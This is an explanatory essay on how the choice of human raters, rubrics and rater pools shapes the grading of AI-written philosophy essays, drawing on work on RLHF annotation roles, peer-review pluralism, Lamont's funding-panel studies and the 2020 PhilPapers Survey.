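# Who Grades AI Philosophy: How the Choice of Raters Sets the Standard

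## What grading philosophy involves when there is no answer key

AI systems write philosophy, including essays on free will or the self, objections to arguments, and advice on moral dilemmas. Grading this work means scoring it or ranking it against other work, in order to compare systems, award a prize or train a better model. In arithmetic or programming, a grader can look up the answer or run the code. Philosophy mostly has no answer key, so the grade depends on the judgement of raters, the people who read and score the work. Sometimes a language model, called an AI judge, scores the work instead, but then somebody has to check its scores against people's.

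### Why the key is missing

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call most philosophical questions "conceptual", meaning that nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. The question of whether a chemical causes cancer doesn't qualify, because researchers broadly agree on how to find out, even if nobody has done so yet.

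Philosophers disagree widely on such questions. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) reports a 2009 survey that put thirty questions to professional philosophers, largely in analytic departments. The only view with more than 80% support was that there is an external world and scepticism about it is mistaken. On 23 of the thirty questions, the leading view fell short of 60%. Asked what makes someone the same person over time, 34% favoured a psychological account, 17% a biological one and 12% some further fact beyond both, while 37% gave another answer. Chalmers compares this with mathematics, where by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 and partly solved seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

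Chalmers's explanation, or at least the start of one, is that proofs and experiments begin from premises that nearly everyone in the field accepts, while a philosophical argument for a substantial conclusion almost always has a premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much. The opponent denies it, takes on a few extra commitments, and comes back with a more sophisticated version of the same view.

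A majority vote among experts would be a weak answer key, given those survey figures, and many philosophers would reject it on principle. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes a persistent scepticism about relying on expert testimony to settle philosophical beliefs. It also notes that some philosophers, faced with the lack of consensus, now hold that philosophical questions have no true or false answers.

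*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested AI models as graders of answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Removing the official answer from the grading instructions cut reliability from 0.888 to 0.628, measured by an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that separate gradings agree perfectly. Scores also rose, and they began to depend on how much reasoning the grading model did, which had barely affected them before. These figures don't transfer to philosophers reading essays, because the graders were models and the questions had official answers. But philosophers' grades would probably also depend more on the grader when there is no official answer to check against.

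*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) faced the same problem in trying to classify reasoning automatically. On a sample of about 600 philosophy and psychology questions, its method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.567, where guessing gives 0.5, and did no better than the baseline. The paper attributes this partly to the lack of a simple way to tell which pieces of reasoning were correct without experts marking them.

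None of this makes the grades arbitrary. Cooper and colleagues claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, and easier still when the grader can see the debate they belong to. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob might object that our intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences in cases like the trolley problem, which asks whether it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. He might also object that the theory struggles when the amounts of good are infinite. A grader can see that both objections are sensible, and that the one from intuition is more central, without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The grader can also see that the objection from infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice restricted her claim to finite cases. Chalmers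 describes something similar among philosophers, who can agree that an argument is good, because its premises have independent support and it might well move an undecided reader, while still disagreeing about whether it finally persuades.

This probably works better for single objections than for whole essays. A grader can judge an objection by how much it weakens its target. Someone grading an essay on the self also has to judge the writer's choice of question, method and assumptions, and schools of philosophy differ on these.

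### From task to score

Grading involves a series of decisions, often made by different people. The first is which task to set. The same system will produce different kinds of writing when asked to "Argue for or against the existence of a self" and when asked to "Explain what this passage teaches about the self."

The next choice is the rubric, the written list of weighted criteria that raters apply. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), 13 language models wrote rubrics for 500 moral dilemmas. Each rubric had to contain at least twenty criteria, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important) and assigned to one of five dimensions: identifying the relevant considerations, clear process, logical process, helpful outcome and harmless outcome. The instructions also asked for "theory-neutral" rubrics, in which no criterion names or relies on an explicit moral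 theory. This requires neutrality between utilitarianism and its rivals, for example, but not between ways of doing philosophy, since two of the five dimensions concern clear and logical process and none concerns the reading of a text. That emphasis may be quite right for advice on a dilemma, but someone who used the same dimensions to grade essays would be favouring one way of doing philosophy, perhaps without noticing.

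Then somebody recruits raters. The group they come from is the rater pool, and two or three people from it grade each essay. It may be an expert pool, whose members have training in philosophy, or it may be made up of crowdworkers, who usually have no such training and whom a company pays to label data through an online platform or contractor.

The organisers must also combine the scores. With $n$ raters, and a rubric that gives criterion $c$ the weight $w_c$, the usual recipe is a weighted average:

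$$S(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\sum_{c} w_c\, s_{rc}(e)$$

Here $s_{rc}(e)$ is the score that rater $r$ gives essay $e$ on criterion $c$. The formula does not record how much raters disagree. An essay that every rater marks 6 out of 10 gets the same result as one that half of them mark 3 and the other half mark 9.

The total score is used differently in prizes, benchmarks and training. In a prize, only the top of the ranking matters. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, has to rank all the systems correctly. In training, every score pushes the system slightly towards or away from some way of writing.

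*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, uses an AI judge to grade responses to dilemmas against rubrics, then combines the results into a score. It also includes an uncommon check for whether the rubrics favour particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, each with two possible choices, experts wrote about 500 words of high-quality reasoning for one choice, and other experts wrote equally careful reasoning for the other. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.56). With only 30 pieces on each side, the check could have missed a modest bias, but it is decent evidence that the rubrics don't strongly favour one conclusion over another. Comparing opposite conclusions can't show whether the rubrics favour one way of reasoning.

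### Preference labels and reward models

When the grades are for training, raters often skip the rubric and just pick the better of two answers. Each such record is a preference label. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes what developers do with these labels. They fit a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, so that the answers raters chose get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. Then they train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

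$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. The formula can also estimate the score gap from raters' preferences. If seven raters in ten prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting gap for that pair taken alone is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The gap doesn't reflect why the other three disagreed, and it would be about −0.85 with a pool that split three to seven.

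Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who is president, the question of which poem is better has no single correct answer, and preference labels exist for questions of this kind. Lambert also warns that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative it was compared with, so both may be wrong.

Developers can also train on rubrics. Lambert reproduces one set of instructions for a language model to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. For a philosophical question, somebody would have to decide whose answer to use as the reference.

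### What different traditions reward

A tradition is a body of philosophical work with shared texts, problems and methods. Analytic philosophy dominates universities in the English-speaking world. Continental philosophy, named after continental Europe, is a loose family of movements that includes phenomenology, existentialism and critical theory. Amod Lele (2013), in *continental intimacy analytic integrity*, thinks the real division between the two is over what counts as good work. Analytic readers look for rigorous argument, with a clear thesis, replies to likely objections, and steps from premises to conclusion that would pass as valid in formal logic. Continental readers look for depth of interpretation, which means grasping a philosopher's explicit claims, unstated assumptions and underlying worldview. Lele also observes that when graduate students are asked about their dissertations,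 analytic students usually name a topic, such as meta-ethics, while continental students name a person, such as Habermas.

Times Higher Education's *The great divide* makes a similar distinction. Continental philosophers present their own views through readings of the great texts, a habit the philosopher Barry Smith called "textual deference", whereas analytic philosophers prefer to use argument or analysis.

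"Non-Western philosophy" is a catch-all label for traditions that share no single way of writing. India's Sanskrit tradition is one well-described example. According to *Changes and continuities in the practice of Sanskrit philosophical commentaries* (2021), commentary was the standard way of writing philosophy in Sanskrit, and it is wrong to think of it as pedantic or unoriginal. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Concealed Art of the Soul* describes most schools of Indian philosophy as growing out of commentaries on foundational texts, and then commentaries on those commentaries. According to *Further thoughts on Sanskrit philosophical commentaries* (2021), commentators don't advertise their innovations but present them as part of a tradition of explaining truths that were available all along. They move between the meaning of a single word and the largest questions without treating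 the word as lesser work, and they constantly engage with their predecessors. A rater who expects a paper to announce its contribution on the first page could easily mistake such a text for a summary.

All these labels are contested. Many analytic philosophers, especially in ethics and political philosophy, make little use of formal logic, while Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology and is standard reading in continental philosophy, cared a great deal about it. Clear terms and explicit assumptions are arguably marks of good philosophy in any tradition. Some philosophers conclude that the analytic-continental divide is a historical accident, a matter of who reads whom, while Lele sees a deeper and more lasting difference between worldviews. Even if the divide is only a matter of who reads whom, it causes a problem for grading. If people trained on one side have largely stopped reading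 the other, raters drawn only from that side will lack practice in judging the other's work.

### Two essays on the self

Suppose an AI system writes two essays on whether a person has a lasting self. Essay A argues by numbered premises. It states a thesis about what would make someone the same person over time, tests it against imagined cases such as a teleporter that destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and revises the thesis when a counterexample succeeds. Essay B closely interprets a Buddhist dialogue in which a monk compares a person to a chariot. It examines what the comparison is meant to do, how the key terms work and which rival readings fail, and develops its own view of the self through this interpretation.

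The rubric has two criteria, "rigour of argument" and "depth of interpretation", each with half the weight. It is pluralist, meaning that work from different traditions is meant to count equally.

The essays start out equal on paper, but a rater has to do different work to grade each one. The premises in essay A are numbered, so the rater can attack them one at a time. Essay B's reasons are scattered through the interpretation, and the rater must reconstruct them before judging how rigorous they are. Depth of interpretation is also hard to grade. A rater who knows the Buddhist text can tell a penetrating reading from a strained one, while a rater who doesn't can see only that the essay is detailed. Essay A interprets no text, so some raters would give it almost nothing for depth, while others would give it credit for a careful account of its opponents. The rubric doesn't cover any of this,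 so each rater has to decide how to handle it.

The stated standard is the rubric's definition of good work, which here is rigour and depth in equal parts. The effective standard is whatever actually earns high scores. The two can differ even when every rater is honest and has read the instructions carefully. Anyone can learn the stated standard from the rubric before any essays come in, but identifying the effective one requires the scores and some knowledge of who gave them.

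Even a long and careful rubric leaves room for raters' own judgment. The rubric that Cooper and colleagues used precisely defines the scores on seven dimensions. But when an argument depends on whether something is intuitive, raters must combine their own intuition with a guess at what the average human would find intuitive. Cooper and colleagues report that their own intuitions influenced such ratings, although differences over how to interpret a text caused much more of their disagreement. They also accept that different raters might have produced different results.

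## Deciding what the raters are for and whose judgement should count

Whether it matters that other raters would have given different scores depends on what the organisers want from raters. If a company wants an AI system to write philosophy to the company's taste, a rater whose scores differ from the company's has made a mistake. But that rater may have noticed something everyone else missed if the aim is to find out which essays are good. The organisers therefore have to decide what the raters are for before they work out how many Buddhist scholars to recruit.

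*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose preference labels train language models: extension, evidence and authority. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method in Lambert's textbook. Coyne's examples include tone, offensive language and medication dosage, but the distinction also applies fairly well to philosophy essays.

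### Extension, evidence and authority

In extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They try to answer as the designers would, and designers who disagree with a score have no reason to defer to it. A good philosophy pool therefore consists of people who can predict the designers' scores. Graduate students who had practised on a hundred essays marked by the designers might well do better than eminent professors with firm views of their own. An error is any departure from the score the designers would have given, even if the rater is right about the essay. Suppose the designers think that close readings of old texts are mostly padding. A Buddhist scholar who gives 9 out of 10 to essay B, the interpretation of the chariot dialogue, has then made an error, while a rater who has never read the dialogue and gives the essay a 4 has not. This goal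 is coherent, though it may sound perverse, and OpenAI had roughly the same one when it screened raters for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, by their agreement with its researchers.

When raters serve as evidence, their judgements give the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what some community believes or prefers. For philosophy, the two corresponding questions are "Is this essay good?" and "Would philosophers think it good?", and they require different pools of raters.

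To find out whether the essay is good, organisers need the people most likely to judge it correctly. Essay B needs someone who knows the dialogue and the rival readings of it, and essay A, the one with numbered premises, needs someone who knows the debate on personal identity. These raters can make mistakes, such as overlooking an invalid step or taking a strained reading for a deep one. If organisers want to find out what philosophers would think of the essay, they need a sample that mirrors the profession, or a few people who are unusually good at predicting its opinion. A member of the sample can hardly be wrong, except by being careless or misreporting their own opinion, so the main risk is that the sample doesn't match the profession.

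In the authority role, raters' judgements count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares such a pool to a small legislature. Its members must be a random or representative sample of the population they speak for, and the designers must agree to be bound by their judgements. For philosophy, that population might be everyone who will use the system. A score, like a vote, then can't be wrong on the merits. Coyne adds, however, that a judgement about some quality must still be a reasonable view of that quality. A rater who marked essays by their length, for example, would not meet this requirement.

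Disagreement also means something different in each role. Say that seven raters in ten prefer essay A. In the extension role, the designers treat the other three judgements as noise, and may drop those raters if they keep dissenting. If the ratings are evidence of what philosophers think, the split is the finding, and reporting only that A won would omit most of it. In the authority role, a majority might settle the matter, but somebody would have to argue that this is fair, especially if the same three people lose every time.

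As evidence about which essay is better, a majority is worth something if each rater does better than chance and their errors are unrelated. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If nine raters each have a 60% chance of picking the better essay, the majority picks it about 73% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{9-k}\approx 0.73$$

But people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If all nine learned in graduate school that commentary is a lesser form of philosophy, they will probably misjudge the same essays. If they always voted together, nine raters would be no better than one, and the chance would stay at 60%. So high agreement between raters is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. Coyne thinks measuring agreement makes sense for extension and for evidence about facts, but not for authority or for evidence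 about a community's preferences, where there is no reason to expect people to agree.

The evidence role seems to fit some parts of grading philosophy essays but not others. Coyne rules it out for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Philosophical questions such as whether the self exists seem to meet that description, but raters don't have to settle them to grade an essay. They can judge whether essay A's conclusion follows from its premises, which has an answer, and whether essay B mistranslates a key term, which usually has one. There is probably no such answer to how much weight a valid argument should get relative to a penetrating reading.

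Coyne mainly recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each, which seems right here. Raters can supply evidence about validity and about accuracy to the text, but the designers, or some group with the standing to do so, have to set the weights. Designers who write "half each" into a rubric have already set them, so raters who quietly treat rigour as 80% of the grade are making a mistake, however good they are at philosophy.

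Some combinations of roles don't work. Organisers can't claim that a pool speaks for a population after removing the members who disagreed with them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers themselves want raters to follow an independent standard. This seems to be true of a pluralist rubric, since its designers want each tradition's standards applied, whatever their own taste. They should choose raters for their knowledge of those standards rather than for agreeing with the designers.

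Vague instructions lead raters to judge by different standards. If a company tells raters only to "rate the quality of this essay", some will guess what it wants, some will apply their own standards, and some will try to judge as a typical philosopher would. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters often disagree. Coyne also warns against describing the raters' role one way in public while using them in another. A company that trained philosophers on its own marked examples, dropped those who disagreed, and then announced that "philosophers rated our model highly" would be passing off its own judgement as theirs.

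### How philosophers judge and are judged on mixed panels

Academic funding panels have long had to rank work from fields with different standards. Michèle Lamont, a sociologist at Harvard, studied such panels for her book *How Professors Think* (2009). *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) describes the method and some of the results. The study covered twelve panels in five American fellowship competitions in the humanities and social sciences. The researchers observed three panels and conducted 81 interviews, usually within days or weeks of the decisions. Of these interviews, 66 were with 49 panellists and 15 were with programme officers and panel chairs.

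Almost all the panellists thought their deliberations had been fair. They described fairness as judging each proposal by the standards of its own field, which the researchers call "cognitive contextualization", rather than by the same general criteria, as earlier writers had suggested. An anthropologist rated a political scientist's project highly because it involved an enormous amount of fieldwork for a political scientist, and said the same project from an anthropologist would have scored lower. A political scientist reported keeping quiet about history proposals, feeling unqualified to judge them.

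A pluralist rubric requires much the same of its raters, so it is encouraging that academics think they can do it. But the evidence is mostly what they said about their own fairness, and the study didn't test whether the best proposals won. The panellists also met in person, so anyone who judged one field by another's standards faced objections from colleagues and perhaps from the programme officer, whereas a rater scoring essays alone at home faces neither.

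Philosophy had a hard time on these panels. *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry, 2009) quotes an interview about the book in which Lamont said that philosophers don't believe outsiders are qualified to evaluate their work, and that outsiders often discounted what philosophers said as misplaced intellectual superiority. Harry, a philosopher, thought this was exactly right. He added that most philosophers can't state definitive criteria for what makes something philosophically interesting, even to their own students, although being interesting is one of the discipline's key values. If so, a rubric written by philosophers will probably leave out something philosophers reward.

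Lamont (2009), in *Disciplinary pecking order, what defines theory, what is a philosopher*, recalls that programme officers had to remind panellists to "be kind" to philosophy. Panellists also singled philosophers out for failing to explain why their research mattered. Lamont concedes that philosophy may have been isolated because the panellists were humanists and social scientists. Analytic philosophers have more contact with cognitive psychologists, linguists and legal theorists, and might have fared better with them. The sample of philosophers is also small, at two of the 49 panellists.

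One of the study's three serious conflicts was over a philosophy proposal. A political theorist supported it, but an anthropologist, a historian and a scholar of Romance languages thought it treated its topic as universal and neglected detail. The theorist replied that it was unusually attentive to history and complexity for a philosophy proposal. This didn't persuade the opponents, who thought the applicant had strayed into their fields and should meet their standards. The programme officer had to call a vote, which panels try to avoid.

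Both sides could agree that work should meet the standards of its own field and still disagree about which field that was. The same problem will arise with AI-written essays. An essay that uses the chariot dialogue to attack a current theory of personal identity could go to a scholar of Buddhism or to an analytic metaphysician, and the two might grade it very differently.

### Four ways to set the shares

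Organisers can choose raters in proportion to the profession, so that if a tenth of philosophers work in a tradition, a tenth of the raters come from it. This is the obvious rule when the ratings are meant to show what philosophers think. It also leaves organisers little room to favour their friends and keeps a tiny clique from having as much say as a large body of trained people.

The main difficulty is that the size of a tradition partly reflects earlier decisions about whose work to publish and whom to hire. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, give the example of *Mind*, a leading British journal that G. E. Moore began editing in 1921. Moore, a founder of analytic philosophy, decided more or less alone what to print, and claimed to be continuing his predecessor's impartiality between schools. Idealism, the view that reality is ultimately mind-like, was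 then one of the main schools in Britain. From 1926 until at least 1940, *Mind* printed three full-length papers in favour of one of idealism's two main branches and none in favour of the other. Other British journals kept publishing idealists throughout this period.

One reader commenting on *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy*, a post about the paper on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, suggested that Moore may simply have recognised bad work. Katzav and Vaesen infer a change of policy from how suddenly the contents changed. That evidence can't establish how good the excluded papers were, but it does show how much one person's taste could affect which work the profession saw, whatever the stated policy. Publication in journals like *Mind* helps people get jobs, so a headcount of today's philosophers will partly reflect such choices.

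Proportional shares also give raters from small traditions little say over work in those traditions. If 5% of the raters in a pool were trained in a tradition and each essay goes to three raters chosen at random, only about 14% of the essays from that tradition will reach at least one of them.

Katzav and Vaesen make the best case for drawing equal numbers of raters from each philosophical tradition, although they are writing about journals. They argue that philosophers have no agreed grounds for thinking that any approach reliably answers philosophical questions, so it makes sense to hedge by supporting several. Equal numbers also seem the natural choice if the rubric is pluralist. If the raters' judgements are used as evidence, variety has some value of its own, because people with different training notice different faults.

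Yet giving each tradition an equal share of the raters doesn't ensure that an essay is judged by its own tradition's standards. With four traditions and random assignment, on average three-quarters of an essay's raters will come from outside its tradition. The result depends on whether those outsiders can apply the standards of the essay's tradition, as Lamont's panellists said they did for work outside their own fields. Equal shares also require a list of traditions, a major problem discussed separately below.

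Shares can be set **by expertise in the essay's topic**, so that they vary from essay to essay. Specialists in personal identity grade essay A, and scholars of Buddhist philosophy grade essay B. This is the best rule for finding out whether a reading is accurate or an objection is new, and it resembles what academics already do. *Beyond blind faith*, by Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, found that panellists' rules for interdisciplinary work, such as deferring to expertise and respecting each discipline's sovereignty, gave experts the most influence. Katzav and Vaesen likewise want journals to assess each paper by standards that match its approach.

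But the scores no longer share a scale. If the Buddhist scholars give essay B an 8 and the metaphysicians give essay A a 7, essay B may be better, or the Buddhist scholars may be more generous. This matters little if the aim is to improve each kind of essay separately, but it makes a single ranking hard to interpret. Some raters could read both kinds of essay and link the two scales, but they would need to know both traditions well, and few people probably do. Somebody also has to decide what each essay's topic is, which is what Lamont's panel disagreed about.

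**Raters' judgements could be weighted in proportion to the public affected.** If an AI system gives the public moral advice, the public arguably has a claim to decide what kind. This is the natural rule for the authority role. Coyne thinks that leaving such choices to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism, and that decisions with a large impact should go to a representative body. Katzav and Vaesen similarly argue that because academic philosophy depends largely on taxes and tuition fees, its standards should serve the goals of the people who pay for it.

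But most of the public doesn't belong to a philosophical tradition in the relevant sense. Someone raised as a Buddhist may never have read a Buddhist philosopher. A representative sample could reasonably decide whether an AI system should present several moral outlooks or argue for one, but most of its members would have trouble spotting an invalid argument or a bad translation. It is also unclear who counts as affected. A product's users, one country's citizens and everyone alive would make very different pools of raters.

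### The case for a mostly analytic pool

Many analytic philosophers would say that these rules are too even-handed. They would argue that their methods are clearer, easier to check and better suited to judging arguments, so a pool of raters should favour people who have mastered them.

Timothy Williamson of Oxford is a prominent defender of those methods. *Must Do Better* (Williamson, 2006) argues that philosophers know more about truth and realism than they did forty years earlier because they have stated their intuitions with great logical precision. Williamson wants them to go much further, with a method largely inspired by mathematics. The philosopher Neil Levy describes analytic philosophy as working within a paradigm, Thomas Kuhn's term for the shared problems, assumptions and methods that hold a science together. Levy says continental philosophers share far fewer assumptions.

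If Levy is right, analytic raters should agree with one another more and find it easier to justify a low mark by pointing to a particular step. That is an advantage for anyone running a grading exercise. When a rater writes that premise 4 uses "same" in two senses, a reader from any tradition can check premise 4.

Katzav and Vaesen reply that "clear" and "rigorous" here describe a local style. They call the mainstream versions "m-clarity" and "m-rigour" to avoid assuming that these are the same as clarity and rigour. M-clarity partly means being easy for other mainstream philosophers to understand. To that extent, saying that analytic work is clearer comes close to saying that analytic philosophers find it easier to read, just as a Sanskrit scholar might find a Sanskrit commentary easier to read. M-rigour includes assumptions about which starting points are reasonable and which authors deserve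 a reply. If analytic methods reliably settled philosophical questions, the people who use them ought to agree more, but the disagreement in the survey Chalmers reported was largely within analytic departments.

Appealing to expertise doesn't avoid this problem. An analytic philosopher's credentials are a doctorate, a post and publications, and other analytic philosophers awarded most of them. Philosophy Now's *Analytic Philosophy Continental Literature* makes the same point: "It is always other professionals who decide who counts as a professional." Organisers who defend a mostly analytic pool by citing its members' credentials are therefore assuming that analytic philosophers are good judges of philosophy, which is what they needed to show.

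In a 2011 paper that Katzav and Vaesen discuss, Williamson argues that philosophy is a normal academic discipline, so we should presume that its practitioners have real expertise until critics show otherwise. He says progress would stop if every claim to expertise had to be tested first. Katzav and Vaesen respond that we can let philosophers carry on in the hope of progress without presuming that their methods are reliable, and that persistent disagreement would undermine the presumption anyway. The presumption also gives no reason to prefer analytic raters if it covers every established academic field, since continental philosophers and scholars of Indian philosophy have doctorates, posts and journals too.

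The charge of circularity shows that analytic philosophers' credentials can't establish that they are better judges overall, but it doesn't show that they are poor judges. Physicists also certify physicists, and few people think this makes physics suspect, because outsiders can see whether the predictions come true. Philosophy has some outside checks too, though far fewer. For example, an invalid inference is invalid whoever trained the rater, and a grammar can rule out some translations.

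A narrower case for analytic raters still holds. They have a lot of practice at finding gaps in explicit arguments, and others can check the gaps they find. That is a reason to give them much of the say on "rigour of argument", but little reason to let them dominate on "depth of interpretation". Some may not even want to reward depth. *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), a critical talk on Williamson's method, lists a preference for precision and rigour over depth and profundity among that method's main features. A rater with that preference would struggle to give depth half the marks.

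A doctorate may not be enough to qualify someone to judge even rigour. In Daily Nous' *A Call for Higher Standards in Philosophy*, the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright accepts the analytic standards but complains that philosophers regularly fall short of what they teach undergraduates. Organisers who want raters to catch bad arguments would do better to test that ability than to rely on doctorates.

A company can also avoid the dispute by saying that it wants analytic essays. It can then recruit analytic raters in the extension role without claiming that they are the best judges of philosophy in general. But it can't present their grades as judgements of every kind of philosophy.

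### Who draws up the list of traditions

Giving each tradition an equal share of the rater pool requires deciding what counts as one tradition. The lists below are invented but plausible, and each divides the pool equally among its items.

| Traditions on the list | Analytic share | Continental share | Non-Western share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analytic, continental, non-Western | 33% | 33% | 33% |
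| Analytic, continental, Buddhist, Hindu, Confucian, Islamic, African | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| Analytic, phenomenology, existentialism, critical theory, non-Western | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Someone who wanted analytic essays to do well could argue for the first list without changing the rubric. An advocate of continental philosophy could correctly point out that phenomenologists and critical theorists have different methods and deserve separate places.

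If a committee draws up the list, someone still has to choose the committee. Katzav and Vaesen see this problem in journals that try to become pluralist. The small group that picks the reviewers will probably under-represent the existing variety, as will a team of two or three reviewers. Organisers could instead include any tradition above a certain size, measured by journals, courses or association members. But a tradition's size within the profession would then decide whether it gets in, and equal shares were supposed to remove the influence of size.

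A list also leaves out philosophers who belong to no school. Katzav and Vaesen want room for them, and propose treating all available and proposed standards as equally credible, whoever puts them forward. This removes the need for a list, but it also seems to let in arbitrary standards. A Daily Nous reader asked, for example, what to do about the proposed standard that papers mentioning the actor John Stamos should be published. Katzav and Vaesen also want reviewers to consider whether a work is novel and significant, and they expect student-level work to fail. But someone has to judge significance, so we still have to decide whose judgement should count.

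The other rules have the same problem. Proportional shares require a decision about who is a philosopher, and Lamont's sociological definition, under which a philosopher is someone who takes the label and gets it from others, leaves open which others count. Expertise requires a list of topics, and a public pool requires a boundary around the public. Somebody has to decide, and the decision does less harm if the systems rank in the same order under every reasonable list. Organisers can check this by reweighting the scores they already have, provided that each tradition has enough raters.

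Katzav and Vaesen propose reducing the organisers' power by opening reviewing to anyone interested and letting authors name some of the standards for judging their work. With AI-written essays, the person who sets the task can name the standards. If they ask the AI system to "interpret this dialogue as a scholar of Buddhist philosophy would", they settle in advance whose standards apply, and the organisers can choose a pool of raters without listing the world's traditions. If they ask "Is there a lasting self?", the AI system can answer in any tradition, and the organisers will then have to decide who should judge the answer.

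## What is known about the pool of professional philosophers

Organisers who want their raters to match the profession's mix of traditions need to know how many philosophers work in each. No worldwide count seems to exist, and the closest substitute is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the successor to the 2009 survey that Chalmers used to show how widely philosophers disagree. PhilPapers is an online index of philosophical writing, and Chalmers ran both surveys with David Bourget, a philosopher at Western University in Canada. They mainly wanted to learn what philosophers believe, but they also asked about country, doctorate, specialism and tradition.

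### Who answered the 2020 survey

According to PhilPapers, the survey's target population was 7,685 philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers emailed all of them and sent reminders. Of these philosophers, 6,112 worked in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US. The other 1,573 worked elsewhere and had published in English. In all, 1,785 philosophers completed the survey, a response rate of 23%.

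Of the respondents, 1,004 worked in the US, 203 in the UK and 123 in Canada. Together with Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, these English-speaking countries account for 81% of those who named an affiliation. Ten respondents worked in France, fewer than in Norway. The published list of countries includes Mexico, the lowest entry with five respondents, but not India or mainland China.

The question about tradition offered three answers, and 1,430 respondents chose "analytic", 113 "continental" and 169 "other tradition". Another 73 gave no answer. Among those who answered, about 84% chose analytic, 7% continental and 10% other. People who chose "other" could type in a name. The most common entries were "both" (17) and pragmatism (13), the mainly American school that ties the meaning of ideas to their practical effects. The published entries, each given by at least three people, include no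 Asian or African tradition.

These labels are a rough guide to what someone can judge. A philosopher with analytic training may have spent twenty years on Buddhist texts and still tick "analytic". Bourget and Chalmers also asked which dead philosophers respondents would name themselves or their work after, as in "Humean" or "Kantian". Aristotle came first with 238 respondents, followed by Hume with 221. Nagarjuna, the Indian Buddhist philosopher, had 15 (fewer than 1% of respondents), Confucius had 7 and the Buddha had 6. The number of respondents who could grade essay B, the interpretation of the chariot dialogue, is probably small too, but these answers are weak evidence of it, since a scholar can know Buddhist texts thoroughly without being a follower of anyone in them.

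The analytic 84% also differ in what they want from philosophy. When Bourget and Chalmers asked all respondents for philosophy's most important aim, 56% endorsed understanding, 42% truth or knowledge, and 31% wisdom, with some people endorsing more than one. An analytic majority that large must include people who gave different answers, so two analytic raters could easily reward different essays.

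### Who was on the list

Bourget and Chalmers used different rules in different countries to build their sampling frame, the list of people a survey can reach. In the six English-speaking countries, they included all permanent and tenure-track staff in philosophy departments that award bachelor's degrees and have at least four members. Elsewhere, a philosopher also needed at least one publication in an English-language journal or with an English-language publisher, and so did at least three colleagues in the same department. A professor in Lyon who wrote only in French was therefore ineligible, as was one who published in English but whose colleagues didn't.

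Bourget and Chalmers focused on English-speaking philosophers because they lacked good information about philosophers who don't publish in English, and because most of their questions came from English-language debates. They were open about this limit. The announcement on PhilPapers gives the survey's main aim as finding out the views of professional philosophers "in the English-speaking world", and *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* describes the respondents as "English-speaking philosophers".

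The survey therefore can't show the make-up of world philosophy, or even roughly what share of the world's philosophers are analytic, because the list leaves out most of the people needed to estimate this. An organiser who recruits 84% analytic raters and calls the pool "representative of philosophers" is matching it to the people who answered one English-language survey.

The list is also incomplete within the English-speaking countries. *Philosophy Departments Today* (Bradburn, Townsend and colleagues, 2025) surveyed American departments and estimated that 744 of them awarded philosophy degrees in autumn 2023 and employed 8,620 philosophy teachers. About 2,900 of those teachers were off the tenure track, and 1,760 of these worked part-time. A list of permanent and tenure-track staff leaves such people out, although many have the same doctorates and some may be keener than a full professor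 to grade essays for money. The survey doesn't show whether they work in different traditions from permanent staff. The list also misses scholars who study philosophical texts in departments of religion or Asian studies, where many specialists in Buddhist philosophy work.

### The questions and who was willing to answer them

The 2020 survey had 100 questions. About fifty came from metaphysics and epistemology, the study of what exists and of what we can know, and about thirty from ethics, politics and other questions of value. None came from non-Western or non-analytic traditions. Bourget and Chalmers wanted multiple-choice questions that at least half of the target population would recognise, and they found it too difficult to come up with such questions from other traditions.

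This result is unsurprising, because in a mostly analytic population a question from Buddhist philosophy can pass the recognition test only if a great many analytic philosophers know it. The test was sensible for a survey of opinion, since there is little point in asking people about debates they have never heard of. But it also meant that the largest group decided which questions everyone else had to answer.

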